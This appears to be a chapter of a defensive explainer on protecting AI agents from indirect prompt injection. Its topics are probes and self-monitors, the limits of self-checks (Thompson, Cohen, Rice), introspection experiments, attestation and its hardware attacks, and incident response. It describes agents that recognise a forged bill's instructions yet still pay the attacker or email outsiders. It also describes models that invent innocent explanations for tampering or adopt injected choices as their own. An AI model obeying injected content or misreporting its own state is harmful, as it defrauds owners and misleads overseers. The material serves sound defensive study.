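Kariyappa and Suh also tested the monitors against an attacking model that rewrote each failed attack up to eight times, using the defended model's replies as feedback. PIM reduced successful attacks by 56% on Gemma and 45% on GPT-5.3, while SOM reduced them by 49% and 30%. Both helped Claude less. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the attacks arrived in the user's message and came from a different benchmark. They do suggest that persistent attackers would get past both monitors fairly often.

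The two monitors failed for different reasons. PIM had warned the model in almost all the attacks that still succeeded, but the model broke the rule anyway. SOM more often reviewed a bad draft and accepted it.

Both monitors sometimes raise false alarms. PIM gave unnecessary warnings on 0.2% of harmless requests with formatting rules for Gemma, 2.4% for GPT-5.3 and 12.2% for Claude. An unnecessary warning does less harm than a blocked bill payment, because the agent can still finish the task. The checks also raised Gemma's median response time from 46.8 seconds to 54.8 with PIM and 69.4 with SOM. That delay would be annoying in a conversation but hardly matters for a bill due next week.

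### How a linear probe works

A probe doesn't ask the model anything. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. These numbers are the model's activations, also called its hidden states. If they differ consistently between contexts with and without an injection, a simple formula can pick up the difference:

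score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. A standard function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a probability.

Suppose a model had only three activations, h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), the probe's weights were w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8), and its bias was b = −0.6. The score would be 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 73%. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the probe would raise an alarm.

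In the preprint *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) read the activations at the end of the context, when the model has processed the whole bill but hasn't yet written a word or requested a payment. On Qwen3-8B, a small model, the best probe at this point had an AUROC of 0.976. The best probes scored 0.935 after the model's reasoning and 0.794 after it had written a tool call.

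The probe learns its weights from labelled examples. Dong and colleagues labelled each moment 1 if the latest tool result contained an injection and 0 if it didn't. For the household's agent, the labels would be:

| Latest tool result | Label |
|---|---|
| Search results listing the electricity company's email | 0 |
| The forged bill | 1 |
| The medication list from the health record | 0 |

The last label is 0 even though the agent is already following the attacker's instructions when it reads the medication list. These labels record exposure to an injection, not whether the agent obeys it. The program therefore has to respond when the bill arrives, because it may not get another alarm.

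### Results on eight models

Dong and colleagues trained probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They took the training examples from AgentDojo's office and Slack settings. The hardest test used the banking and travel settings, with attack wordings and standing instructions that hadn't appeared in training.

The probes' AUROC in this test ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated, because Dong and colleagues chose the best-scoring layer for each model on the same test. A probe trained on English examples from Qwen3-8B also scored 0.940 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo, which is encouraging because some text filters failed on Kurdish and Arabic.

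A detector could get a high average score by catching clumsy attacks that the agent ignores anyway. To check whether the probes were doing this, Dong and colleagues had another language model rewrite injections until the agent obeyed them, and kept 500 successful runs for each of two models. The probes scored 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B, so they could still detect injections in the activations of models that were about to obey them.

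### The gap between registering and acting

To study this gap, Dong and colleagues looked at 634 moments when the probe had correctly flagged an injection in Qwen3-8B's context. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts, so they had GPT-5.4 read the reasoning and the tool call that followed.

| What the reasoning and action showed | Moments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a possible attack | 196 | 30.9% |
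| Mention of the risk, but no successful defence | 298 | 47.0% |
| Mention of the risk and a safe action | 140 | 22.1% |

The largest group is the most worrying because the model described the danger in its reasoning but still failed to defend against it. A developer who reads only that reasoning might assume the agent was protected. The exact shares depend on GPT-5.4's judgement and come from one small model facing some of the hardest attacks, so they may not hold for newer models.

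Dong and colleagues found that the signal exists before a model is trained to act as an assistant. Their probes scored 0.964 and 0.945 on early versions of two models that had only been trained to predict text. The researchers suggest that later training doesn't reliably connect this signal to safe behaviour.

Their remedy makes that connection while the agent is running. When the probe's probability exceeds 50%, the program inserts a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, written in the first person as if by the model. The warning says that the latest content may contain an injected task, and tells the model to return to the user's request and take only facts from the content. The program repeats the warning for the next three steps, which helps if the agent opens the bill now and makes the payment later.

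On Qwen3.5-27B, this cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to 0%. The table compares it with two simpler defences that don't use a probe. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | No defence | Reminder after every tool result | Warning at every step | Warning when the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
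| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |

Most of the security gain came from the warning itself, since inserting it at every step stopped about as many attacks as inserting it only when the probe fired. Using the probe let the agents finish more ordinary tasks, because they didn't get the warning when nothing was wrong. On Qwen3.5-27B that advantage was small. A plain reminder after each tool result, without any probe, did almost as well, with 89.0% of tasks completed compared with 89.7%, a difference of two runs out of 291. The weaker models gained more from the probe and the inserted warning.

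Some attacks still succeeded after the warning appeared. In one run, the user had asked for a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. The model reasoned only about that question and found the right restaurant. In its next tool call, it followed the injected instructions and sent an email to an outside address. A firewall with a list of permitted recipients would have blocked that email regardless of the model's reasoning.

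### When a probe learns position and length

A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled 1 from those labelled 0, which may not be the presence of an injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, an October preprint by Kale and Vishwanath (2026), showed how much this matters for probes trained by Dong and colleagues' method.

The usual test compares the moment when an injection arrives with other moments in the same attacked run, but these moments also differ in other ways. In AgentDojo, injections tend to arrive at predictable points, after the agent has opened a file or an email, and they make the text longer. A classifier can use these clues to tell the moments apart without detecting anything malicious.

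Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that used only seven numbers. Four described the position in the conversation, such as the number of steps so far, and three described text length. The classifier scored an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model's activations or the words in the tool results. An injection probe could therefore score very well on the usual test by learning little more than the position in the conversation. Testing on new settings doesn't solve this problem if injections arrive at similar points there too.

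This also makes the scores of 0.999 and 0.992 on successful attacks less convincing. That test compared injected moments with other moments in the same runs, so some of the apparent detection may have come from differences in position and length.

A fairer comparison holds those clues constant. Kale and Vishwanath paired each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. In one example, the task is to pay a bill for 98.70. The attacked bill contains instructions to send money elsewhere, and the clean twin is the bill without them. They also made harmless look-alikes, which kept the attack's formatting but replaced its demand with a notice such as a change of meeting time.

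Probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins across six models. Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as examples of harmless text. The table shows the median share of each type of text that the probes flagged at a 50% threshold.

| Text | Familiar applications, usual training | Familiar applications, better training | New applications, usual training | New applications, better training |
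|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the better data removed most of the false alarms and barely reduced detection. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probes flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text. A probe trained on office tasks and then used to protect a bank account might miss many such attacks.

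Adjusting the threshold recovers some of this loss, but not reliably. Kale and Vishwanath first set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool results in the training applications. In new applications, the improved probes caught a median of 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 80% for the usual probes. When they set the threshold on the new application's own traffic instead, the improved probes caught 74% and the usual ones 87%. The better training data reduces false alarms, but whether it improves detection in a new application depends on the model and the threshold.

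They also trained an ordinary text classifier on the improved data. In familiar applications, it caught a median of 100% of successful attacks, compared with 95% for the probes, so reading the activations gave no advantage there. But its threshold transferred badly to new applications, where it caught only 38%, compared with the probes' 82%. The results in familiar applications may also be too high, because AgentDojo uses the same attacker's bank account throughout its bank setting, and a classifier can learn to recognise that account.

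### Seeing an injection and obeying it

A probe that detects injections perfectly would still raise alarms about attacks that the agent ignores. The preprint *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tested whether activations can also show which injections an agent is about to obey.

Sinha gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 280 cases from AgentDojo's office setting. Forty had no injection. In the other 240, the model's next tool call served the attacker 141 times.

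The first probe was trained to separate the 141 cases where the model obeyed the attack from all the others. It mostly learned to detect the injection, because that was the easiest way to separate most of its examples. It raised an alarm before the harmful tool call in all 141 cases, but it also raised one in all 99 cases where the model ignored the attack and in 18 of the 40 cases with no attack. Among attacked cases, its AUROC for telling obedience from resistance was only 0.672.

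Sinha then trained a probe only on attacked cases, so it could not predict obedience just by detecting an injection. It predicted whether the agent would obey the injection with an AUROC of 0.853, up to two steps before the tool call. A classifier that read only the visible text scored 0.855. Obedience was therefore partly predictable, but the activations had no advantage over the text in this test.

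When Sinha asked the model how likely it was that the context contained an injection, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.969 to 1.000. Its ratings of how likely it was to comply had an AUROC of only 0.615, not far above chance. An agent's statement that it has noticed an attack and won't follow it is therefore weak evidence of what it will do next, at least for a model of this size.

Sinha found that activations in two other small models also helped predict obedience, with an AUROC of about 0.9 for each. But Qwen didn't obey any attacks in the bank setting, so its results don't show whether a probe could predict a fraudulent payment. The program also recorded each model's chosen tool call without running it, and a live agent might behave differently after seeing the call's result.

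The two kinds of detection suit different decisions. An exposure alarm shows the owner which email to distrust, even if the agent ignored the instructions in it. Predicting whether the agent will obey could help decide whether to interrupt the task, but an AUROC of about 0.85 would mean missing some attacks or stopping many safe tasks.

### Probes in products

Companies already use injection probes. Kale and Vishwanath, citing Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, report that the company runs them on tool results across many of its products. They give no detection or false-alarm rates for those probes and took their own measurements on open models, so their results can't show how well Anthropic's probes work.

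The main attraction of a probe is that it adds little computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. It can therefore screen every tool result. As with some text filters, anything it flags goes to a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath estimated the load on that check for a million tool results, 1% of them attacks. At a threshold of 50% in familiar applications, a probe trained in the usual way would flag 315,000 results, and one trained on better data would flag 74,000. At one second per result, the second check would take about 88 hours with the first probe and 21 hours with the second.

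The owner of an agent that runs on a closed model can't add a probe, because the company doesn't give customers access to the model's activations. Dong and colleagues instead gave conversations produced by other models to Qwen3-8B and probed Qwen's activations. This probe detected injections about as well as the probes built for the original models. An owner could run a small open model as a separate monitor, though it would need access to every bill and medical record that the agent reads.

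An attacker who knows about a probe can craft text that produces harmless-looking activations, but none of these studies included attacks optimised against the probe.

A probe would help a household most if its alarm restricted the agent automatically. If the probe fires when the agent opens the electricity bill, the program could lock the medical record and refuse payments to anyone outside the saved-payee list until the task ends. A false alarm would then do little harm, since the agent could still pay its regular bills. But like a text filter, a probe might miss a forged bill that changes only the account number.

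## Why a system cannot fully certify its own integrity

An owner can rely on a probe or any other self-check only while the software that runs it is intact. An attacker who has altered that software, and not just hijacked the agent's context, can make the check report that nothing is wrong.

An agent's own report that it hasn't been compromised is weak evidence. A check run on a separate computer can be much stronger, even if it misses some attacks. Mathematical proofs rule out a detector that never makes a mistake, but they don't rule out detectors that are nearly always right, or simpler checks to which the proofs don't apply. One such check, attestation, can show that nobody has altered the agent's software, but not that the agent is ignoring the instructions in a forged bill.

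### How much an "all clear" is worth

Suppose a bank's customers run 10,000 agents, and attackers have compromised 100 of them. Every agent runs a self-check. A clean agent reports "all clear" 99% of the time. A compromised agent still reports "all clear" 90% of the time, because the attacker has usually altered the check or its inputs.

The bank would then receive an "all clear" from 9,801 clean agents and 90 compromised ones. The chance that an agent is compromised, given that it has reported "all clear", is

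P(compromised | all clear) = 90 / (90 + 9,801) ≈ 0.91%.

The chance was 1% before the report, so the bank has learned almost nothing.

Now suppose the bank uses a check that runs on a computer the attacker doesn't control. It has the same false-alarm rate but misses only 10% of compromised agents. Ten compromised agents pass, along with the same 9,801 clean ones, so the chance that an agent that passes is compromised falls to 10 / 9,811, or about 0.10%. The table adds a third case, in which the attacker fully controls the self-check and makes it report "all clear" every time.

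| Check | Compromised agents that pass | Chance of compromise after "all clear" | Chance of compromise after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check, partly controlled by the attacker | 90 of 100 | 0.91% | 9.2% |
| Self-check, fully controlled by the attacker | 100 of 100 | 1.01% | 0% |
| Independent check | 10 of 100 | 0.10% | 47.6% |

If an attacker fully controls an agent's self-diagnosis, an "all clear" very slightly raises the probability that the agent is compromised, because only clean agents ever raise an alarm. If the attacker lacks full control, an alarm is more informative than an "all clear", since it raises the probability of compromise from 1% to about 9%, which is enough to justify a closer look.

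Having the agent check itself again doesn't help much. If an attacker has altered the check to report "all clear", it will probably report that every time.

These rates are assumptions, and the attacker largely determines the important one, which is how often a compromised agent passes its own check. The independent check must also use data the agent doesn't control. A monitor on a separate computer adds little protection if it gets its list of recent payments from the agent, because a compromised agent can leave a payment out. The monitor should get the list from the bank.

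### Thompson's compiler

Having an expert read the agent's code may not solve this problem. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a computing award lecture by Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed how an alteration can survive such a review.

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into binary code, which the computer runs. The compiler for the language C is itself written in C, so programmers use the existing compiler to build the next version. Thompson's attack exploits this:

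1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a second password that the attacker knows.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so the attacker adds another change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once and installs the binary as the official compiler.
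4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean. But the installed compiler still adds the second password to every login program it builds. It also adds both changes to every new compiler it builds, so rebuilding everything from the clean source doesn't remove them.

An agent might check its own integrity by comparing its files with the originals, but it has to read those files through other software on the same computer. If an attacker has altered that software, it can supply the original files to the check and run different ones, so the check finds nothing wrong.

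Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they didn't write themselves, however carefully they inspect the source. He added that an attacker could plant the same kind of change in lower-level software or in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, and that the change gets harder to find as the level gets lower.

His attack fails if the altered compiler doesn't recognise the programs it is meant to change. Fred Cohen, a pioneer of computer virus research, proposed a countermeasure based on this weakness in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). Programmers could write a new login program and compiler so different from the originals that the altered compiler wouldn't recognise them in the time available and would compile them correctly. This works because the new programs come from outside the altered system and the attacker didn't anticipate them.

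### Cohen's self-contradicting program

Cohen also proved that no program can always decide correctly whether another program is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs with a copy of itself.

The proof starts by supposing that somebody has built a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D answers either "virus" or "not a virus", and is always right. An attacker who has a copy of D can then write a program called CV, for "contradictory virus", which works like this:

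1. CV runs D on CV's own code.
2. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing.
3. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.

If D answers "virus", CV does nothing harmful, so D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program, so D is wrong again. D could avoid a wrong answer by never finishing, but then it would give no answer at all. D fails in every case, so a perfect detector can't exist.

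The same construction works for an agent with a bank account. Suppose a checker is meant to decide whether any given program will ever send money to a thief. An attacker could write a program that runs the checker on itself and sends the money only if the checker classifies it as safe.

The practical reason to prefer an outside check to a self-check is that an attacker inside the system can change the self-check's report. Cohen's proof does not support this preference, because it covers every detector that tries to judge all programs, including one on a separate computer.

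Cohen thought that watching what a program does couldn't reliably detect viruses either, because a virus uses the same system services as legitimate software. A compiler that builds a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus.

### From viruses to Rice's theorem

Cohen's result is one case of a much wider limit. Evans explains the connection in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* through the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for every program.

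Evans shows that a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. Suppose someone wants to know whether a program P ever finishes. They redirect any changes P makes to files into a temporary copy, so that P can't infect anything, and then add an instruction to infect a real file after P finishes. The combined program infects a file if and only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether P finishes, which Turing had proved impossible in general.

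This argument applies to more than viruses. Replacing "infect a real file" with "send the owner's savings to a stranger" would prove that no program can perfectly detect theft. The general result is Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a particular behaviour, unless all programs have the behaviour or none do.

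### What the proofs leave possible

These proofs show that every detector must fail on some program, but not that it must fail often. A detector might fail only on strange programs that nobody would write except to defeat it. Evans points out that makers of virus scanners accept some errors, and choose between annoying customers with false alarms and missing more viruses.

Cohen made a similar point about individual viruses. A defender can devise a scheme to detect any particular virus, but an attacker can then write a virus that evades that scheme. If a virus always begins with the line "1234567", a program can refuse to run any file that starts with that line, but the attacker can then shorten the line to "123456".

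The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of possible states, so in principle someone could run a program until it either finished or repeated a state. This isn't practical, because a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

A more useful way around the proofs is to ask an easier question. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) proposes a kind of risk assessment that a program can always complete for a large class of program behaviours. The firewall Progent similarly limits the form of its rules so that its solver can compare them.

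A firewall can also block a harmful action without predicting it. The household's firewall does this by checking each payment against the saved-payee list. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that disrupts malicious behaviour couldn't be perfect, but it would need a precise definition of "malicious" that doesn't rule out useful programs.

Deciding whether two files are identical is also easy. A checker that compares the agent's software with an approved copy doesn't have to determine what either one does, so the proofs don't apply to it.

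### Swapped words and edited reasoning

The proofs concern detectors that judge every possible program. Several experiments have tested the more modest hope that a language model would notice and report when someone had interfered with it. None of them involved bank fraud, so they show how well models notice interference in other settings.

The simplest experiment changed a model's words as it wrote them. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) asked 19 open-weight models 100 factual questions, such as how many days there are in a week. The models came from families including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, and had roughly 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Each model went through 10,100 trials.

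Cetoli measured each model's surprisal over the next eight tokens of its own answer. The surprisal of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. For all 19 models, average surprisal was higher after a swap than in a normal answer, by 0.06 to 0.54. An increase of 0.54 means the model gave its own next tokens about 42% less probability on average.

Fewer than 0.1% of all the answers stated that a word had been replaced, although between 1% and 46% of answers, depending on the model, remarked on an odd word. Three of the 19 models also served as judges and classified the answers by majority vote. Some answers gave innocent explanations instead. One Qwen model apologised for writing "rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!", another blamed a typo in the user's question, and a Gemma model claimed it had been trying to be playful.

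The rise in surprisal doesn't show that the models identified interference, because nonsense words make any text harder to predict. Nobody had told the models that interference was possible, and a typo is a reasonable guess about a strange word. Even so, an owner who read one of these explanations would look for the wrong problem. The models were also fairly small, and some were compressed, so larger ones might do better.

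Warning a model that its reasoning may have been altered helps less than one might expect. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on difficult science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They altered half of the reasoning texts that the models write before answering, told the models that this might have happened and asked whether it had.

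The models usually did only modestly better than guessing, which would have been right 50% of the time. In many tests, the difference was too small to rule out chance, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, the models did no better than guessing. They spotted changes in another model's reasoning about as well as in their own, which suggests that they were looking for oddities in the text and had no special knowledge of what they had written.

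Napa and colleagues then told the models what kind of change they had made and asked where it was. The models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on the general knowledge questions, but almost never found a deleted or reworded one. When the researchers inserted a step that sounded relevant but didn't follow from the rest, the models' accuracy at detecting a change fell well below 50%. An attacker who wanted an agent to pay a false account would probably also insert a step that sounded relevant.

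### Planted answers

Developers often "prefill" a model's answer by writing the beginning themselves and having the model continue. An attacker who controls the software around an agent could do the same, for example by adding an earlier message in which the agent appears to have already checked a new bank account.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can recognise such planted text. They first found harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. They then planted text in which the model seemed to argue for the opposite choice, and later asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

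Claude Opus 4.5 did particularly well among the eight models in this test. It flagged 9% to 35% of the planted texts, depending on how the researchers inserted them, and never flagged text it had written itself. If the household's bank used this as a self-check, an "all clear" would lower a 1% chance of tampering to between 0.65% and 0.91%.

Models recognised planted text much more often when the question was changed. With the most effective method, Opus 4.5 recognised 95% of one type of planted text. But warning models in advance also made them deny writing more of the text that was their own. When models were asked only to continue an altered conversation, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever mentioned the change, and they rarely did.

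Some of the successes came from superficial clues. In one set of coding tasks, the test software had left hidden formatting tags in the planted messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these as a reason for its answer. Several models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything in these coding tasks, including most of its own successful work. An attacker who copied the agent's usual style and formatting would remove some of these clues.

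The ability to recognise planted text was also partly separate from the ability to resist it. In 28% of cases where the researchers had written the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 followed the planted text and only later recognised it. Similarly, probes can detect an injection that the agent then obeys.

### Changes inside the model

An attacker who has altered a model's weights or the program that runs it can change the model's activations directly, without leaving strange text for the model to notice. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models could detect this kind of change. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

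The method is called concept injection. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a list of numbers that represents the concept. He added those numbers to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, told the model that he might be injecting "thoughts", and asked whether it had detected one.

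Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions Lindsey found. The released Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

The result is scientifically notable, but a 20% detection rate is too low for a security check. If the model reported nothing unusual, a 1% chance of tampering would fall only to 0.8%. The alarms are harder to assess, because zero false alarms in 100 trials could still occur if the true false-alarm rate were about 3%. At that rate, only about 6% of the alarms from the bank's 10,000 agents would be real. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, two of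 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

Another of his experiments shows more directly why an altered system's account of itself can't be relied on. Lindsey made the model answer a question with an unrelated word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Normally, the model said it was an accident. But when he had also added the numbers representing "bread" to its earlier activations, the model sometimes accepted the word as its own choice and invented a reason for it. Someone who could change the model's internal state could therefore sometimes change its account of what it had intended.

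How a model is asked about tampering can affect its answer more than the tampering does. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then removed them before asking the model about them. With a plain question, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

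After an injection, the probability of a "yes" answer came close to 100% around layer 60 of the model's 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. A developer with access to the model's layers could detect an injection even when its written answer was "no".

But the document that helped this model lowered Llama-3.3-70B's average accuracy on altered and unaltered conversations from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is below chance. A developer would have to find the right wording for each model, and an attacker who could edit the prompt could choose wording that reduces the model's accuracy.

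Even a correct alarm may not identify what went wrong. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B also reported internal tampering when only the input text had been altered. The models may have been detecting that something was odd, whatever its source. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could often tell that something had happened but could not reliably tell what it was. A household that received such an alarm would not know whether to delete a suspicious email or replace the agent's software.

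Training could make models much better at detecting injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a small amount of extra training let models detect up to 95.5% of them, with no false positives. Such a model might help a developer find accidental faults or crude tampering. It would give less protection against an attacker who can alter the weights, because that attacker could also train the ability away.

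### How attestation works

In attestation, separate hardware or software signs a measurement of which code, model and settings are running. The strongest forms sign with a key that the agent's software can't read because it is built into the processor or a security chip.

Suppose the household's agent runs on a company's server, and the bank will give it a payment token only if it is running an approved version. The process could work as follows:

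1. When the server starts, code built into the hardware calculates a hash of the first program before running it. That program hashes the next one before running it, and so on, up to the agent's code, model weights and settings.
2. The hardware combines these hashes into a single measurement, m. For each new component, it replaces m with H(m, H(component)), where H is the hash function. As in a tamper-evident log, later software can add to the measurement but can't remove an earlier entry.
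3. The bank sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
4. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number with its private key.
5. The bank checks the signature, using a certificate from the hardware's manufacturer. It also checks the random number and compares the measurement with a list of approved values.
6. If everything matches, the bank issues the payment token.

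If an attacker has changed a single model weight, the measurement won't match and the bank will refuse. The altered software can't sign a false measurement because it doesn't have the hardware's key. It also can't reuse a genuine answer from last week, because that answer contains an old random number.

The bank also has to know that it is connected to the server that the hardware measured. Otherwise an altered server could pass the bank's question to an unaltered one and return that server's answer. To prevent this, the signed message can include the public key for the encrypted connection, so that only the measured server can use the connection.

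Attestation shows only that the software is the version somebody approved. It doesn't predict what the software will do, so it avoids the limit Cohen proved. But if the approved version contains a hidden flaw, such as one added by a compiler like Thompson's, the measurement will still match.

### What attestation misses

Attestation wouldn't detect the forged electricity bill. The bill changes the text in the agent's context but not the agent's code, weights or settings, so the hardware would correctly report that an approved agent was running, even while that agent was paying the attacker.

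Passing attestation is much weaker evidence of integrity when most attacks hijack an agent's context and leave its software unchanged. Suppose that 80 of the bank's 100 compromised agents have a hijacked context, and the other 20 have altered software. An attestation system that caught all 20 and never raised a false alarm would still pass the other 80 and the 9,900 clean agents. The chance of compromise after a pass would be 80 / 9,980, or about 0.8%. The independent check that lowered the chance to 0.1% would have to detect both kinds of attack, for example by also comparing the agent's payments with the owner's saved payees.

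A measurement made at start-up also doesn't cover everything that happens later. An attacker might exploit a bug in the running program, or plant an instruction in the agent's saved notes. The hardware could measure the notes too, but they change whenever the agent saves something, so the bank would have no approved value to compare the measurement with.

The list of approved values also takes work to maintain, because every update to the model or its settings changes the measurement. If the company that runs the agent doesn't publish the new value, the bank has to either block its customers' agents or accept software it can't identify. An agent on the owner's laptop is even harder to cover with a list, because the owner may have installed any combination of tools and settings.

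### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation moves the owner's trust from the agent's software to the hardware underneath it, the kind of lower level Thompson warned about. Researchers have broken this hardware several times since 2025.

Servers that offer strong attestation usually encrypt the protected program's memory so the company running the server can't read it. In autumn 2025, a team that included researchers from KU Leuven published an attack called Battering RAM, in which someone with physical access to the server installs a circuit board costing about $50 between the processor and the memory. The board behaves normally while the server starts, so the server passes its checks. Later, the board redirects some of the processor's memory requests. The attack worked against protections from Intel and AMD on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

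A few weeks later, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that works on newer servers with DDR5 memory. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they watched encrypted data travel to and from the memory and recovered the secret keys that Intel's hardware uses for attestation. Anyone with such a key can sign a false measurement for software that isn't running on protected hardware.

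Both attacks need physical access to a server, and Intel and AMD say their protections aren't designed to stop physical attacks. StackWarp, which researchers at the German security centre CISPA published in January 2026, doesn't need physical access. It lets someone who controls an AMD server's main software interfere with a program inside a protected virtual machine, even after that program has passed attestation. AMD has issued patches for it.

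A thief who sends forged bills by email is unlikely to have either kind of access, so these attacks matter most when the company running the server is dishonest or someone has broken into it. A stolen attestation key is a wider problem because the thief can use it far from the server it came from. Before accepting a signature, the bank should check whether the manufacturer has cancelled the key, but this helps only after someone has discovered the theft.

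## Stopping a hijacked agent and recovering from the damage

The owner of a hijacked agent has to stop it without relying on its cooperation, because the agent can falsely report that it has stopped.

Stopping the agent quickly limits the loss, but whether the owner gets any money back depends mainly on how the agent paid and on the law. US banks have begun telling customers that the customer bears any loss their own agent causes. Federal rules largely support the banks when an agent oversteps its instructions, but are much less clear when a stranger has hijacked it.

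### The order of the response

Suppose the owner sees that 98.70 for electricity went to an unknown account, with the family's medications in the payment reference. A sensible response has six steps:

1. Hold pending payments. The owner freezes the account or card in the bank's own app, or phones the bank. This comes first because a payment that hasn't left yet is the only loss the owner can still prevent completely.
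2. Cancel the agent's credentials with whoever issued them. The bank cancels the payment token, the hospital or intermediary cancels access to the medical record, and the email provider ends the agent's sessions. Deleting a password from the agent's settings isn't enough, because the attacker may have a copy.
3. Stop the agent and whatever it started. It may have scheduled a payment, added a payee, launched a second agent or set the owner's email to forward to a stranger. These continue after the agent itself has stopped.
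4. Copy the logs before resetting anything. The log kept outside the agent's reach shows what it read and did, and the owner will need it to find the source of the attack and to support a claim.
5. Restore the agent's software, settings and memory from a copy made before the attack.
6. Return access in stages, with new credentials. The agent might first read bills without paying them, then pay saved payees up to a low limit, and get its usual limit back after a month without errors. Access to the medical record should come last, if at all.

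A control that carries out the second and third steps at once is often called a kill switch. It has to work on the bank's side or in the program that executes the tool calls, because typing "stop" to the agent only adds another line to a context that already contains the attacker's instructions.

Even a proper cancellation may not take effect immediately. Some servers check only an access token's signature and expiry time, so a token that lasts an hour may keep working for up to an hour after the owner withdraws consent. At the rate of $200 a minute used earlier, the owner would lose $12,000 in that hour unless a spending limit stopped the theft sooner. Changing a password can also leave existing sessions logged in, so the owner should end those separately.

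### The cost of stopping in mid-task

An interrupted agent can leave a task half done. It may have moved money out of savings without paying the mortgage, or cancelled one insurance policy without starting the next. The owner can check the log to see which steps the agent completed.

A restarted agent may pay the same bill twice if it was stopped after the bank accepted the payment but before the agent recorded it. Developers can prevent this by attaching a unique number, called an idempotency key, to each payment before sending it. A bank that supports these keys carries out a payment only once, however often it receives the same key.

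Because of these costs, it doesn't make sense to shut an agent down at every alarm. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *S* the loss that stopping would prevent and *c* the cost of the interruption, stopping is worthwhile on average when

pS > c.

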